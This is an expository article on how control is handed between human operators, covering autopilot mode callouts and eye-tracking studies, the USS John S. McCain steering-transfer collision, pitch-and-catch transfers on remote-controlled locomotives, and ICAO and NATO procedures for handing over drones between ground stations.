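Researchers can use eye-tracking to check whether pilots look at the annunciator as well as talk about it. Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens tested 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, in a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Three times during the flight, the researchers changed a mode on the annunciator to see whether the pilot would notice. They also recorded how the pilots handled changes of runway, altitude and speed, and afterwards tested their understanding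 of the automation.

The team later reported that the pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the automation displays. They often failed to verify modes they had selected or to notice automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at a mode without working out what it meant for the aircraft. The study tested one pilot at a time, with an experimenter in the other pilot's role, so it cannot show whether a real colleague would have caught the lapses.

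Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) studied callouts and eye movements in two-pilot crews. They found that crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the annunciator, paying it particularly little attention when they did not expect the mode to change. Such a crew can still make correct callouts, because a pilot who has just selected a mode usually knows what the annunciator will show. Its callouts are therefore least reliable when the aircraft does something unexpected, as it did at Douala.

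*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cautions that pilots can look at an indication without understanding it, and can also know something they did not look at. For instance, a pilot who does not look at the annunciator might infer the mode from the way the aircraft is moving. Eye-tracking can therefore show that a pilot skipped the check, but other evidence, such as what the pilot does next, is needed to show that the pilot was wrong about the mode.

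Later studies tracked both pilots' eyes but did not repeat the callout experiment. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, recorded 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot engaged, the pilot flying looked less at the attitude indicator, which shows bank and pitch, and more at the navigation display. The monitoring pilot did not compensate for this but shifted attention the same way. Their average time on the attitude indicator fell from 58.5 to 39.8 seconds, while time on the navigation display rose from 36.4 to 50.5 seconds.

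This may explain what went wrong at Douala. A second pilot offers little protection against a false belief that both pilots share. If both thought the autopilot was on, both had less reason to watch the bank angle. The growing bank could have alerted them to the mistake even after they had missed the annunciator.

In *Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring's Aircraft State Awareness During Go-Around Execution* (2017), Dehais, Behrend and colleagues gave 12 airline crews an unexpected go-around in full-flight simulators. Once the crews were below 200 feet, a controller told them to abandon the landing, turn to a heading of 340° and level off at 2,500 feet. These instructions differed from the published procedure. Only three crews read the whole instruction back correctly the first time. Six crews strayed from the assigned heading or altitude, mostly because they had trouble with the autopilot's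 control panel.

In one of those crews, the monitoring pilot announced a heading of 340° but dialled in 240°, and the other pilot did not check the setting. The monitoring pilot looked at the annunciator, then turned to the speed and the flaps, and the aircraft went 40° off its heading. The annunciator would not have revealed the mistake, because it shows that a heading mode is active but not which heading the pilots have selected.

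The study's table of crews also suggests that checking helps. The monitoring pilot visually checked the assigned path in all six crews that kept to it, but in only one of the six that strayed. However, twelve crews is a small sample, and a crew that is coping well has more time to check, so the check may be partly a sign of good flying rather than its cause.

Dehais and colleagues also compared their results with those from the 747 simulator. In both studies, the pilots flying divided their attention among five instruments and views in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.88. This gives some support to the earlier findings on where pilots look, but a comparison of five averages is weak evidence, and it does not cover callouts.

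### The case for saying it aloud

Even a callout from memory can help the other pilot, who learns what the speaker believes and can compare it with the annunciator and object if they differ. A silent check may be just as accurate, but neither the other pilot nor an instructor can tell whether it took place. The FAA committee makes this point against procedures that rely on each pilot checking alone. Pointing at the annunciator avoids some of the problem, since a pilot who points is probably looking and the other pilot can see the gesture, but busy crews can skip the pointing too.

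This defence of callouts depends on the listener checking what he hears. At Douala the first officer could have caught the mistake from the captain's callout, but nothing in it gave him a reason to doubt it. Replying "command" would have helped only if he had first read the annunciator instead of just repeating what the captain said.

The committee thinks a mixed procedure may work best, with callouts for unexpected changes and pointing or silent checks for routine ones. That would reduce the burden on crews, but engaging the autopilot after take-off is a routine change, and a crew that makes callouts only for unexpected changes could miss a failed engagement. Under the committee's scheme, airlines may also require callouts for expected changes at critical stages of flight. Autopilot engagement is a good candidate for this exception, since a pilot who wrongly believes the autopilot is on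 may let go of the controls when nothing else is flying the aircraft.

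## The USS John S. McCain: a transfer that nobody had to accept

A warship's crew can steer from several stations, in case one is damaged. Only one station controls the rudders at any moment, and the crew have to know which. On 21 August 2017, the crew of the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer, lost track of which station had control in the busy Singapore Strait. Although the steering worked throughout, the ship turned across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, whose bow broke into compartments where sailors were sleeping. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

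The destroyer had five steering stations, according to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official report. Four were on the bridge, and the fifth, aft steering, was a reserve station towards the stern. The helmsman normally steered from the helm, which had a wheel and a touchscreen. The lee helm, where a second sailor could take over the throttles, was next to it. The touchscreens were part of a navigation system that the Navy had installed in 2016.

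### What a transfer required

The normal steering mode was computer-assisted manual, in which a computer passes on orders from a wheel or a touchscreen. In this mode, a sailor at each station had to press a button to move steering from one station to the other. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica in 2019, describe both presses as acknowledgements required before steering could move. This was a positive exchange of control with an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action until set conditions are met.

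Backup manual mode bypasses the steering computer and uses analogue circuits. It also removed the need for the second press. The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, dated 23 October 2017, explains that while the helm was steering in this mode, an "offer of control" was open at every other station. A sailor at any of them could accept it from a drop-down menu.

The software made the offer to transfer steering, and the helmsman had no chance to refuse. In practice, any station could take the steering without a reply, even though the process resembled an offer followed by an acceptance.

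The captain had ordered backup manual mode at 04:36, about 45 minutes before the collision. The Navy's written guidance treated computer-assisted manual as the normal mode, but crews on the McCain and similar destroyers often used the backup. Miller and colleagues report that the captain had lost faith in the system, which issued 63 alerts that August, most of them about steering. But The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) reports that the captain did not cite the faults to investigators. He said that backup manual linked the console more directly to the steering and that his crew were more comfortable with it. Captains of other ships had told him they sometimes preferred it too.

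### From the order to the collision

At about 05:19 the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the throttles at the same time. He ordered the lee helm to take over the throttles while the helmsman kept the steering. The boatswain's mate, who supervised both sailors, began to transfer control of the two propeller shafts one at a time. During the transfer, steering control also moved to the lee helm.

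| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | The lee helm takes the steering, and the rudders move to the centre |
| 05:20:47 | The lee helm takes the port shaft |
| about 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| 05:22:04 | The lee helm takes the starboard shaft |
| 05:22:07 | The lee helmsman slows the port shaft only |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes the steering |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes it back |
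| 05:23:24 | The lee helm matches the two throttles |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes the steering again |
| 05:23:58 | The ships collide |

The times come from the Navy's report, which calls the last steering transfer the fifth, although its timeline lists only four.

Nobody has established who made the first transfer. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate all denied touching any control that could have transferred steering. According to PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision*, the NTSB ruled out a malfunction and concluded that someone had probably made a unilateral transfer from the lee helm.

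The helmsman had been holding the rudders one to four degrees to the right against the current. When the rudders moved to the centre, the ship began to drift left. The transfer of the throttles then made the turn worse. The two throttles had been "ganged", so that moving one also moved the other, but the transfer separated them. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller. The starboard propeller kept driving the ship forward for more than a minute and pushed the bow further left.

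By the Navy's figures, the ship turned about 14° in the 85 seconds after steering control moved, and another 33° in the next 80 seconds. The uneven thrust therefore probably did more to turn the ship than the missing rudder order. But a helmsman who still had steering control could have used the rudders to counter it.

For 2 minutes and 22 seconds, the lee helmsman had control of the steering without knowing it. The helmsman beside him knew he had lost control but didn't know that the lee helmsman had it. The crew came to believe that nobody could steer, unlike two pilots who each leave the flying to the other. They therefore looked for a fault instead of asking which station had control. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau found that no one on the bridge checked whether the steering had failed. A failure must have seemed likely after weeks of steering alarms.

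The last transfer caused another problem. The gCaptain forum thread *The Navy Installed Touch-screen Steering Systems To Save Money. Ten Sailors* quotes the NTSB's full report on what happened after the helm regained the steering. The captain ordered the rudders 15° to the right and the helmsman acknowledged, but aft steering took control before he could carry out the order. The aft steering console was still set to 33° left, which the Singapore investigators attribute to a steering test there. The sailor who took control had not checked this setting, and the rudders swung left. Sailors on the bridge said the rudders reached as far as 15° left before aft steering corrected them. By 05:23:43 the rudders were 15° to the right and the turn had almost stopped, but the tanker hit the ship 15 seconds later.

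Two of the four steering transfers thus moved the rudders in a way nobody intended. Even a perfect exchange of "you have the steering" and "I have the steering" would not have prevented this, because the receiving station also has to match its controls to the current rudder order before it takes over.

### What the screens showed

A small box on each touchscreen showed the name of the station in control, in green text that Miller and colleagues describe as only a little larger than the usual type in a word processor. Neither the helmsman nor the lee helmsman noticed that the box named the lee helm. Like the display showing the Kenya Airways crew that their autopilot was off, the box helped only if someone read it.

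The helmsman turned the wheel slightly left and then slightly right to check that he had control, and the ship did not respond. He learned from this that he no longer had the steering, but not which station did. The lee helmsman could have found out by trying to steer, but had no reason to try.

The NTSB also criticised the touchscreen throttles. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes its point that an operator can see and feel the position of a mechanical control, but may miss that feedback on a screen. With two levers side by side, the lee helmsman would probably have noticed that he had moved only one.

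More visible information might not have been enough for the rest of the crew. According to Soule's summary of the NTSB's full report in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, investigators who visited a similar destroyer could read its propeller speed displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. The McCain had such displays too, yet nobody noticed the mismatch for over a minute.

### The emergency override

The helm and aft steering each had a large red button, the emergency override to manual. Pressing it gave that station sole control of the steering, and doing so was the first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button at the helm when the helmsman first reported the problem would have restored his control and probably prevented the collision.

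The helmsman did not press the red button because he thought it would send control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safe navigation, told him to go on to the next step. According to Soule, she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. That had been true a minute earlier, but the lee helm had since taken the steering in computer-assisted mode, so the helmsman could no longer take it back from a menu without the lee helmsman's acknowledgement. His only other option was the red button.

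Many of the crew shared the helmsman's misunderstanding. When an officer ordered aft steering to take over, a sailor there pressed the red button and got control. Another sailor then pressed the button on the bridge, meaning to send control aft, but this returned it to the helm. The first step of the procedure would have given the helmsman control about two minutes earlier.

### The causes the NTSB named

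The NTSB (2019) determined that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures on the bridge. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) lists the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor, along with the crew's loss of situation awareness and failure to follow the emergency procedure. The NTSB also found that the touchscreen system's design made the crew's errors more likely, but did not include this in its statement of probable cause.

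The failures in training are well documented. Sailors could qualify for the helm without showing that they could transfer steering or thrust between stations. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on loan from a cruiser with different controls, and the helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times before that morning. The U.S. Navy acknowledged that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to use the console in a steering emergency. The 14 people on the bridge were also tired, having averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

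The crew could not have learned how to shift steering from one bridge station to another by reading the ship's written procedures more carefully, because the procedures did not explain it. ProPublica had the same difficulty when it built a digital model of the consoles. Its article *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* reports that the Navy's manual did not fully describe how to split steering and thrust in backup mode, and never mentioned the button for ganging the throttles.

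The Navy and ProPublica disagree about how much the navigation system's design contributed to the collision. A Navy spokesman denied that the system had played a major role and blamed human error, complacency and overconfidence. Miller and colleagues at ProPublica argue that the Navy punished sailors for failing to master a flawed system that it did not fully understand either. The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty after the Navy dropped a homicide charge.

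The NTSB's findings support ProPublica on the design, even though the NTSB's statement of probable cause puts oversight first. Training could have helped the crew recover, because a helmsman who understood the red button would have regained the steering within seconds. A required acceptance could have stopped the mistake before it took effect, although a helmsman expecting to hand over the throttles might have accepted a request for the steering without reading it. Even so, he would have had to press something, and might have remembered doing so when the wheel stopped working.

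### Taking control without an answer

The Navy allowed unilateral transfers so that sailors elsewhere on the ship could steer without waiting for an acknowledgement if an attack destroyed the bridge. A flight instructor may likewise take the controls from a panicking student just by announcing it. Requiring acceptance protects against mistaken takeovers, but it can also block a necessary one when the station in control is damaged or empty, or its operator is confused.

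Sailors sometimes claim control by mistake. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a case during an underway replenishment, in which two ships steam close together while one supplies the other. A civilian mariner in aft steering mistook a ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control without permission or any contact with the bridge. The crew returned control to the bridge within a minute of discovering the loss.

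Another crew lost time because they did not know which station had control. As their ship left the pier, the rudders did not respond to the helm. Control had been in aft steering since checks the day before, so when the sailor there operated the switches to take control, he sent it back to the bridge. The crew took up to 20 minutes to find the error while tugs held the ship in place. These cases show that an emergency takeover can go wrong even when the equipment works, but not how often such mistakes happen, because the Naval Safety Command chose them as lessons.

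Safety and speed conflicted less on the McCain than it might seem, because aft steering could already take control with the red button and did not need a menu that left steering open to any station. A separate emergency button lets designers require acceptance for every routine transfer, and it is harder to confuse with a throttle menu. Backup manual mode removed this separation between emergency and routine transfers by letting any station take the steering with the same kind of menu selection that the crew were using to transfer throttle control.

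The crew had to know what the button did, and many did not. It also let the bridge and aft steering override each other, and control of the steering changed three times in 26 seconds. The Singapore investigators think these repeated changes probably added to the confusion about who had control, even though the two stations were talking over headsets. A station that takes over in an emergency may not be able to wait for a reply, but it can still announce the takeover, and anyone who hears the announcement should not press their own button.

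### What the Navy changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy. The most important for transfers was for destroyers with this system to use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. This would keep the two-person requirement in routine use. The NTSB also asked for written procedures for every transfer between bridge stations, instructions for ganging the throttles, and a practical test of sailors' ability to transfer control. It wanted the Navy to apply an established design standard for ship controls when it modernised its consoles. The other two concerned radio use and rest.

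The Navy had already sent instructions to all its destroyers. According to Miller and colleagues, these warned that the system's flexibility could lead to an inadvertent transfer or leave crews unsure which station had control. They also required captains to assign steering and speed to different sailors whenever they used the system. The McCain's captain had ordered this arrangement, but a crew that adopts it before entering busy waters does not have to move the controls in traffic. In autumn 2018 the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations.

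By August 2019 a Navy reform council had carried out more than 100 recommendations, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019). Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that the Navy has also adopted watch schedules that give sailors regular hours of sleep.

Changing the consoles takes longer. In 2019 the Navy planned to fit physical throttles and simpler touchscreens to new destroyers and to 32 existing ones over the following seven years. Physical throttles should make a mismatch like the McCain's easier to notice, but they do not stop one station from taking the steering from another. The two-person requirement has to be active to prevent that, and captains are more likely to leave it on if they trust the computer-assisted mode. The McCain's captain and the two others he had discussed the system with all considered its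 automated functions too complex for crowded waters.

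## Remote-controlled locomotives: a handshake built into the equipment

On the McCain, another station could take the steering without the helmsman's agreement. Some equipment for remote-controlled locomotives prevents this kind of takeover by requiring both workers to press a button before control passes from one to the other.

Railroad crews use locomotives in yards to sort freight cars into trains. Traditionally, an engineer drives from the cab, following instructions from workers on the ground. *Remote Control Locomotive Operations* (Reinach and Acton, 2006) describes how a worker on the ground can replace the engineer by using a control unit worn on a vest. The worker sends commands by radio to a computer on the locomotive, which operates the throttle and brakes. Canadian National began using this method in 1989, and the largest US freight railroads followed, starting in 2002.

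A string of cars can be too long for one person to watch, so two workers may share control of a locomotive, one near each end of the string. Both workers' remote-control units can send the full set of commands, but the locomotive should take driving commands from only one unit at a time. The worker in control is the primary operator, and the other is the secondary. Passing control between them is called "pitch and catch".

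### Pitch and catch, step by step

Peltz's *Method and system for coordinated transfer of control* describes one version of the procedure, which General Electric patented in 2005 (US 6,837,466). Suppose operator A is in control and wants to hand over to operator B.

1. Pitch: A presses the transfer button on A's unit.
2. Stop check: A's unit checks that the locomotive is standing still and that the brake system has the right air pressure. If the locomotive is moving, the unit prompts A to stop it and sends nothing to B yet.
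3. Catch request: A's unit sends a request by radio directly to B's unit.
4. Echo with "wait": B's unit repeats the request back to A's unit, adding a "wait" signal while B decides.
5. Acceptance: B presses the transfer button. B's unit sends the acceptance to A's unit and prompts B to wait. If B does not accept within a set time, the transfer aborts.
6. Final confirmation: A presses the transfer button again. If A does not do so within a second time limit, the transfer aborts.
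7. Change of control: The "in control" light on A's unit goes out and the one on B's unit comes on. A's unit tells the locomotive that it no longer has control, and B's unit tells it that it now does.

Peltz doesn't say how long the two time limits should be or who has control after an abort. But control doesn't transfer before step 7, so A must still have it.

For example, A may be beside the locomotive while B is at the far end of the train, where the crew will next couple cars. A stops the train and presses the button. A gets the "wait" signal while B finishes checking the coupling. B accepts, A confirms, and the lights change. From then on, commands from A's unit carry a "not in control" marker, and the locomotive will not act on A's throttle.

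Now suppose B is talking to the yardmaster and never looks at the unit. A receives the echo and the "wait" signal, but no acceptance. When the first time limit runs out, the transfer aborts. A's light stays on throughout, and B's stays off. A can keep driving, or call B on the voice radio and try again.

The echo gives A information that a pilot offering the controls doesn't get. An echo without an acceptance means B's unit received the request but B hasn't answered it. If there is no echo either, the radio link is the more likely problem.

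If the radio loses B's acceptance, A has nothing to confirm, and the transfer lapses with A still in control. If it loses A's final confirmation, A's unit may have given up control without B's unit taking it, so that neither worker can drive. Adding another message would not solve this, because that message could also be lost, as the coordinated attack problem shows. Peltz does not discuss this case, but it should do little harm, because the locomotive is standing still and neither unit shows an "in control" light.

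### Letting the locomotive's computer decide

In an older design, the computer on the locomotive makes the decision. Horst, Szklar and colleagues (1997) describe it in *Remote control system for a locomotive*, US patent 5,685,507, which belonged to the Canadian company Canac. Each control unit sends its settings and an identifying code to the locomotive two to five times a second. The computer stores a list of the units allowed to control the locomotive and records which one is in command.

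To hand over, A presses a button that relinquishes control. The computer checks that the locomotive has stopped and that the brakes are ready, with enough air in the main tank and no major leak in the brake line. It then waits up to ten seconds for someone to press the reset button on another permitted unit. If B presses it, the computer records B's unit as the one in command. If nobody presses it in time, or the locomotive fails one of the checks, A stays in command.

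Horst and colleagues require the reply so that control moves only to someone who has accepted it. However, the patent's first claim also covers a system without this protection, in which B gets control when A gives it up, even if B hasn't accepted it.

Peltz objects that this design leaves the final decision to a machine on an unmanned locomotive, which may be some distance from both workers. He argues that if the hardware, the software or the workers' coordination fails, no person is "in the loop" to deal with a mistaken transfer. The workers also get no confirmation that the transfer has gone through.

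The first objection is overstated, since the Canac design also requires both workers to press a button. General Electric's version adds a second press by A, after A has learned that B is ready. This lets A call off the transfer if something has changed in the meantime, such as another worker stepping between the cars.

If one computer decides which unit has command, two units cannot have it at once, because the computer stores only one holder. General Electric's design leaves transfers to the workers, and each unit signals whether it is in control. A malfunction could make both units signal that they are. The computer on the locomotive then reports a fault and enters what Peltz calls a "park" state.

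Peltz's objection about confirmation is stronger. A single record settles which unit the locomotive obeys, but the workers may not know which unit that is. Suppose B accepts in the ninth second, after A has decided the offer has lapsed. The computer correctly records B as the holder, but A still believes A is in command.

This kind of mistake could be deadly in a yard, because a worker who goes between two cars depends on the train staying still. If A wrongly believes that nobody else can move the train, A may step onto the track while B can still start it. In a yard, unlike in a cockpit, unexpected movement is usually more dangerous than having nobody in control.

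According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *FRA Regulations & RCL Operations Q&As* (2009), if a locomotive passes a stop signal during a pitch-and-catch operation, normally only the worker operating it at the time can lose certification. The other worker may also be held responsible if acting as an instructor or pilot.

The two approaches are compatible. The locomotive's computer could keep the only record of who is in command and report every change to both units, while still requiring A's final confirmation.

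### A system on the market

A patent does not show that any railroad uses the invention. Reinach and Acton found that practices varied between railroads, and even between yards of the same railroad, partly because the railroads bought from different manufacturers and chose different optional features.

Control Chief's *Train Chief II Locomotive Remote Control System w/Lightweight OCU-BT Operator's Manual* (2005) describes a procedure that differs from those in both patents. The locomotive has a red strobe for one unit and a blue strobe for the other, and the flashing strobe shows which unit is in control. To hand over, A stops the train, puts the direction switch in neutral and the throttle at "halt", centres the train brake switch and presses PITCH. Both strobes go out. B then sets the three switches the same way and presses HORN, and B's strobe starts to flash.

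A therefore gives up control before B has accepted it. Until someone presses HORN, neither worker is in control, and the locomotive can stay like this indefinitely. This gap in control would be dangerous in an aircraft, but the locomotive is stationary.

| | Canac patent | General Electric patent | Control Chief manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the equipment records who is in control | Locomotive | Control units | Locomotive |
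| B's reply | Reset button, within 10 seconds | Transfer button, within a set time | HORN, with no time limit |
| A's final confirmation | None | Second press, within a set time | None |
| Result if B never replies | A keeps control | A keeps control | Nobody has control |
| Sign that control has moved | None described | Light on each unit | Strobe on the locomotive |

The strobes let both workers see the same signal from the machine they are trying to control, but only when both can see the locomotive. Reinach and Acton's participants pointed out that it may be out of sight around a curve or behind other cars. A light on each unit works at any distance but shows only that unit's own status.

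Control Chief's check of B's switches prevents a mistake that the McCain's crew made: taking over at a station whose controls were wrongly set. A worker whose throttle is not at "halt" cannot take over the locomotive, and the unit sounds an alarm and displays an error message.

Using the horn as the reply is less satisfactory, because workers also sound it as a warning. If B blew the horn to warn someone after A had pitched, and B's switches happened to be in the right positions, B would take control without meaning to. This would not start the locomotive moving, but B might not realise what had happened.

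### Stopping first

All three designs require the train to stop before a transfer. Stopping slows the crew down, but it prevents a missing reply or a long wait from leaving a moving train without an operator. It also gives the workers time to talk if they are unsure who is in control.

The interlocks vary in strictness. In the Canac design, the computer uses speed sensors to confirm that the locomotive has stopped. Control Chief instructs operators to bring the train to a complete stop, but the automatic check described in its manual is of switch positions, and a train could still be rolling just after its operator moves the throttle to "halt".

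US guidelines also rely on stopping when the equipment fails. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Notice of Safety Advisory 2001-01* (2001) recommends that a locomotive brake and cut power if it loses a control unit's signal for a set time of no more than five seconds. It also recommends requiring an operator to take two separate actions before the locomotive can start moving. These guidelines are voluntary, and they don't prescribe an exchange of control between two operators.

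Control Chief typically sets the limit for a lost signal at 1.25 seconds, during which the locomotive keeps following the last valid command. When two workers share the locomotive, it needs a working link to both of their control units and makes a full brake application if it loses either link for too long.

### What the secondary operator can still do

The secondary operator cannot drive the train but can always stop it. Peltz lists the emergency brake and the horn among the functions that both units keep, and the Canac design adds the bell. On Control Chief's system, both workers have the emergency stop, the horn and a tilt alarm, which stops the locomotive if a worker falls and the unit stays tipped over for a few seconds.

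The emergency brake meets much of the need that a unilateral takeover meets on an aircraft or a warship, because a yard worker who sees danger usually only needs to stop the train. None of the three designs lets the secondary unit take the throttle from a working primary unit.

The disadvantage is that on Control Chief's system, a primary unit that loses its radio link is still the primary. Its operator has to restore the link and transfer control normally, or someone has to climb into the cab and either reset the system or assign the locomotive to the other unit. The Federal Railroad Administration allows a crew to continue with one working unit, but expects them to hold a thorough briefing so that each member knows their new responsibilities.

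The emergency brake also depends on the radio. One operator told Reinach and Acton that it had once taken seven attempts to make a locomotive apply its emergency brakes. This is a single account that they did not verify, but it is a reason not to treat the secondary's brake as certain to work.

### What operators reported

Reinach and Acton interviewed 78 remote-control operators in 12 groups between March and May 2003, in three places in the United States and one in Canada. They recruited through the operators' unions and did not try to get a representative sample. The American operators averaged 14 months' experience with remote control, and the Canadians averaged 79.

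Their report describes no case of two operators being confused about which of them was in control. This is weak evidence that such confusion was rare. Participants could have mentioned it when the researchers asked about problems in operating the locomotives, but the researchers did not ask about transfers between operators. A worker who was wrong about who had control while the train stood still might also never have found out.

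Some participants also said that when remote control was new, crews were sometimes unsure who was supposed to do what. One operator described a yardmaster who tried to cancel the zone set aside for a crew's remote-control work, which could have left two people authorising movements on the same track. Participants suggested that the secondary's unit should show what the primary was doing, a feature that at least one manufacturer already offered. This would help the secondary notice a misunderstanding as soon as the primary began to act.

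Workers complained much more about accidentally operating the controls. They bumped their units against rail equipment as they climbed on and off, or pressed the wrong switch in thick gloves. In one example, an operator sets the speed to 4 mph and looks up at the cars, then a knock changes the setting to 10 mph. The operator may not notice until the locomotive speeds up.

The requirement for two separate actions did not always prevent this. Some operators had found that after they selected "stop", a single bump of the speed switch could set a new speed if the train was still rolling. When this happened, the bell that normally rings before a train starts did not ring.

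These accounts concern speed, direction and braking, not transfer buttons. General Electric's procedure should tolerate an accidental press well, because a transfer needs two presses from A and one from B, with the locomotive stopped. On Control Chief's system, one accidental press of PITCH could leave a stationary train with nobody in control if the switches were already set for a transfer. B would not gain control without also pressing HORN.

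Radio delays also caused confusion. One operator sent a command, saw no response and assumed that the locomotive had not received it. He began to send a new command just as the locomotive started to move, which caused a fault and stopped it. The echo in General Electric's transfer procedure helps with this problem because it shows the operator that the other unit has received the request.

BLET, a locomotive engineers' union, says its own hazard study found that some features of the control units may make unintended movement more likely. The union has a stake in the subject because remote control can replace an engineer in the cab, but its concern is consistent with what the operators told Reinach and Acton.

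### Why accident rates do not settle the question

The US regulator also commissioned a comparison of the risks of remote-control and conventional yard work, and an analysis of the causes of remote-control accidents. Since May 2003 it has required railroads to identify which accidents involve remote control. Later that year, a congressional committee asked how the accident, injury and death rates of remote-control work compared with those of similar work by crewed locomotives. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety of Remote Control Locomotive Operations* (2004) was a first response to that request.

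Such comparisons can show whether remote control as a whole is safer than having an engineer in the cab, but not whether pitch and catch prevents confusion. Remote control also changes the size of the crew, where the operator stands and how the locomotive responds, and any of these could affect the accident rate. Confusion about who is in control could also be common without causing many accidents, if it happened only while locomotives were standing still.

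Earlier comparisons did not settle the broader question of whether remote control is safer than conventional methods. In 2001 the Federal Railroad Administration noted that companies had reported large falls in accidents as they adopted remote control, but had not adjusted the figures for the number of workers or the hours they worked. It asked railroads to record both. AAR, which represents the railroads, says in *Remote-Control Locomotive Key Facts* that remote control is at least as safe as conventional methods, but its claim is about yard work in general.

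Neither the focus groups nor the accident rates measure how often operators are wrong about who has control. To find out, railroads would have to record transfers that end safely as well as accidents. General Electric's design could make this fairly easy, because every command from the secondary unit carries a "not in control" marker. If the locomotive stored those messages, a railroad could count how often secondary operators tried to use the throttle. Some of the messages would come from switches bumped by accident, but a cluster just after a transfer would suggest that a worker was wrong about who had control.

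## Drones passed between ground stations

Crews usually have to transfer control of a large drone in flight, whereas a yard crew can stop its locomotive before changing operators. The drone's pilot sits at a console in a ground station and flies the aircraft over a radio or satellite connection called the command and control link. Crews transfer control to another station to extend the aircraft's range, to fly it more precisely near an airport, or to keep flying when a console fails.

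The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flights, gives guidance on these handovers in its *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015). The manual counts a transfer to another station as a handover, whether that station is at a different site or the same one. This includes a single pilot moving to a standby station at the same site after a malfunction. The manual does not count a relief pilot taking over at the same station, or two pilots swapping control in a two-seat station, which it compares to an exchange of controls in an ordinary cockpit.

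### What the pilots say and what the equipment checks

Before a handover, ICAO wants the crews to confirm that they have a reliable voice link, that the receiving station is ready and its software suits the aircraft, and that the control link settings match. The two pilots then go through the aircraft's position, fuel, faults and link settings, and any changes to the planned flight, in a briefing where the receiving pilot also confirms that the aircraft is within range of the new station. The receiving pilot should be satisfied with all of this before accepting responsibility.

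A student pilot who answers "I have the flight controls" acknowledges who is flying. Under ICAO's guidance, a remote pilot's acceptance should also mean that the pilot can fly this aircraft from this station. The acceptance is still a spoken assurance, so its reliability depends on the checks that support it.

The equipment mainly checks identity. The new station should identify and authenticate the pilot at log-on, and the link must carry a unique code so that the aircraft communicates only with the right station. ICAO warns that a failed log-on or log-off could let an unauthorised person gain control. These safeguards do not check whether the pilot who logs on has set the controls correctly.

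ICAO's handover procedure ends when the receiving pilot accepts, and does not prescribe a test afterwards that the aircraft obeys the new station. A pilot could test this with a small change of heading. The response takes longer over a satellite link, so an impatient pilot might repeat the command, as one of the locomotive operators did.

The manual is guidance, but binding rules are coming. ICAO's Council has adopted standards for international drone operations as a new Part IV of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international aviation. According to Aviation Business Journal's *ICAO Council Adopts New Standards And Recommended Practices For RPAS*, operators will need a certificate similar to an airline's.

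### Messages relayed by the aircraft

NATO's standard for military drones, STANAG 4586, is meant to let one country's ground stations work with another's aircraft. In a draft of the third edition, NATO defines handover as passing control of an aircraft or its payload, such as a camera, from one control station to another, or as transferring control of the data link. A station may have access at several levels. Level 3 covers the payload, level 4 covers flying the aircraft except for launch and recovery, and level 5 covers launch and recovery.

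These levels are independent, so one station can fly the aircraft while another points the camera. The crews have to agree on what they are handing over as well as to whom, because a pilot who accepts "control" at level 4 can fly the aircraft but cannot land it.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues at the South Korean company Hanwha Systems explain how the handover changed between editions in *Application of STANAG-4586 Ed. 4 based Standardization for Up-to-Dated Interoperability* (2019). The third edition had no handover messages, so the receiving station requested the data link and then authority over the aircraft, using the same messages as a station connecting for the first time. The two stations could not message each other, so their crews had to check the transfer over a separate voice line before, during and after it.

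The fourth edition, from 2017, added a "Positive Handover Authorisation" request and a reply that grants it. The aircraft relays each message to the other station. Kim and colleagues argue that crews then no longer need the separate voice line, and that a simpler procedure is less likely to end in a lost link. They propose a design but report no trials, so it is unknown how many errors it would prevent.

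NATO's handover messages pass through the aircraft, but ICAO recommends a voice link that does not. Completing NATO's exchange shows that both stations have a working link to the aircraft, because each has to send one message and receive one through it. But if the aircraft's radio fails, the crews lose the handover messages along with control. A separate voice line would still let them talk, and nothing prevents crews from using both.

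The steps in the two documents divide between people and equipment as follows.

| Step | How it happens |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the new station is ready and in range | Spoken |
| Brief the receiver on position, fuel, faults and plans | Spoken |
| Identify the pilot at the new station | Equipment, at log-on |
| Request and grant the handover | Spoken in NATO's third edition, messages through the aircraft in the fourth |
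| Switch the data link | Messages between station and aircraft |
| Keep other stations from commanding the aircraft | Equipment, by the link's code |
| Check the result | Spoken in NATO's third edition, not prescribed by ICAO |

The fourth edition also added a timer for critical tasks, such as holding a laser on a target after firing a guided weapon. If the aircraft loses contact with its station during the task, the timer stops other stations from taking control for a set period.

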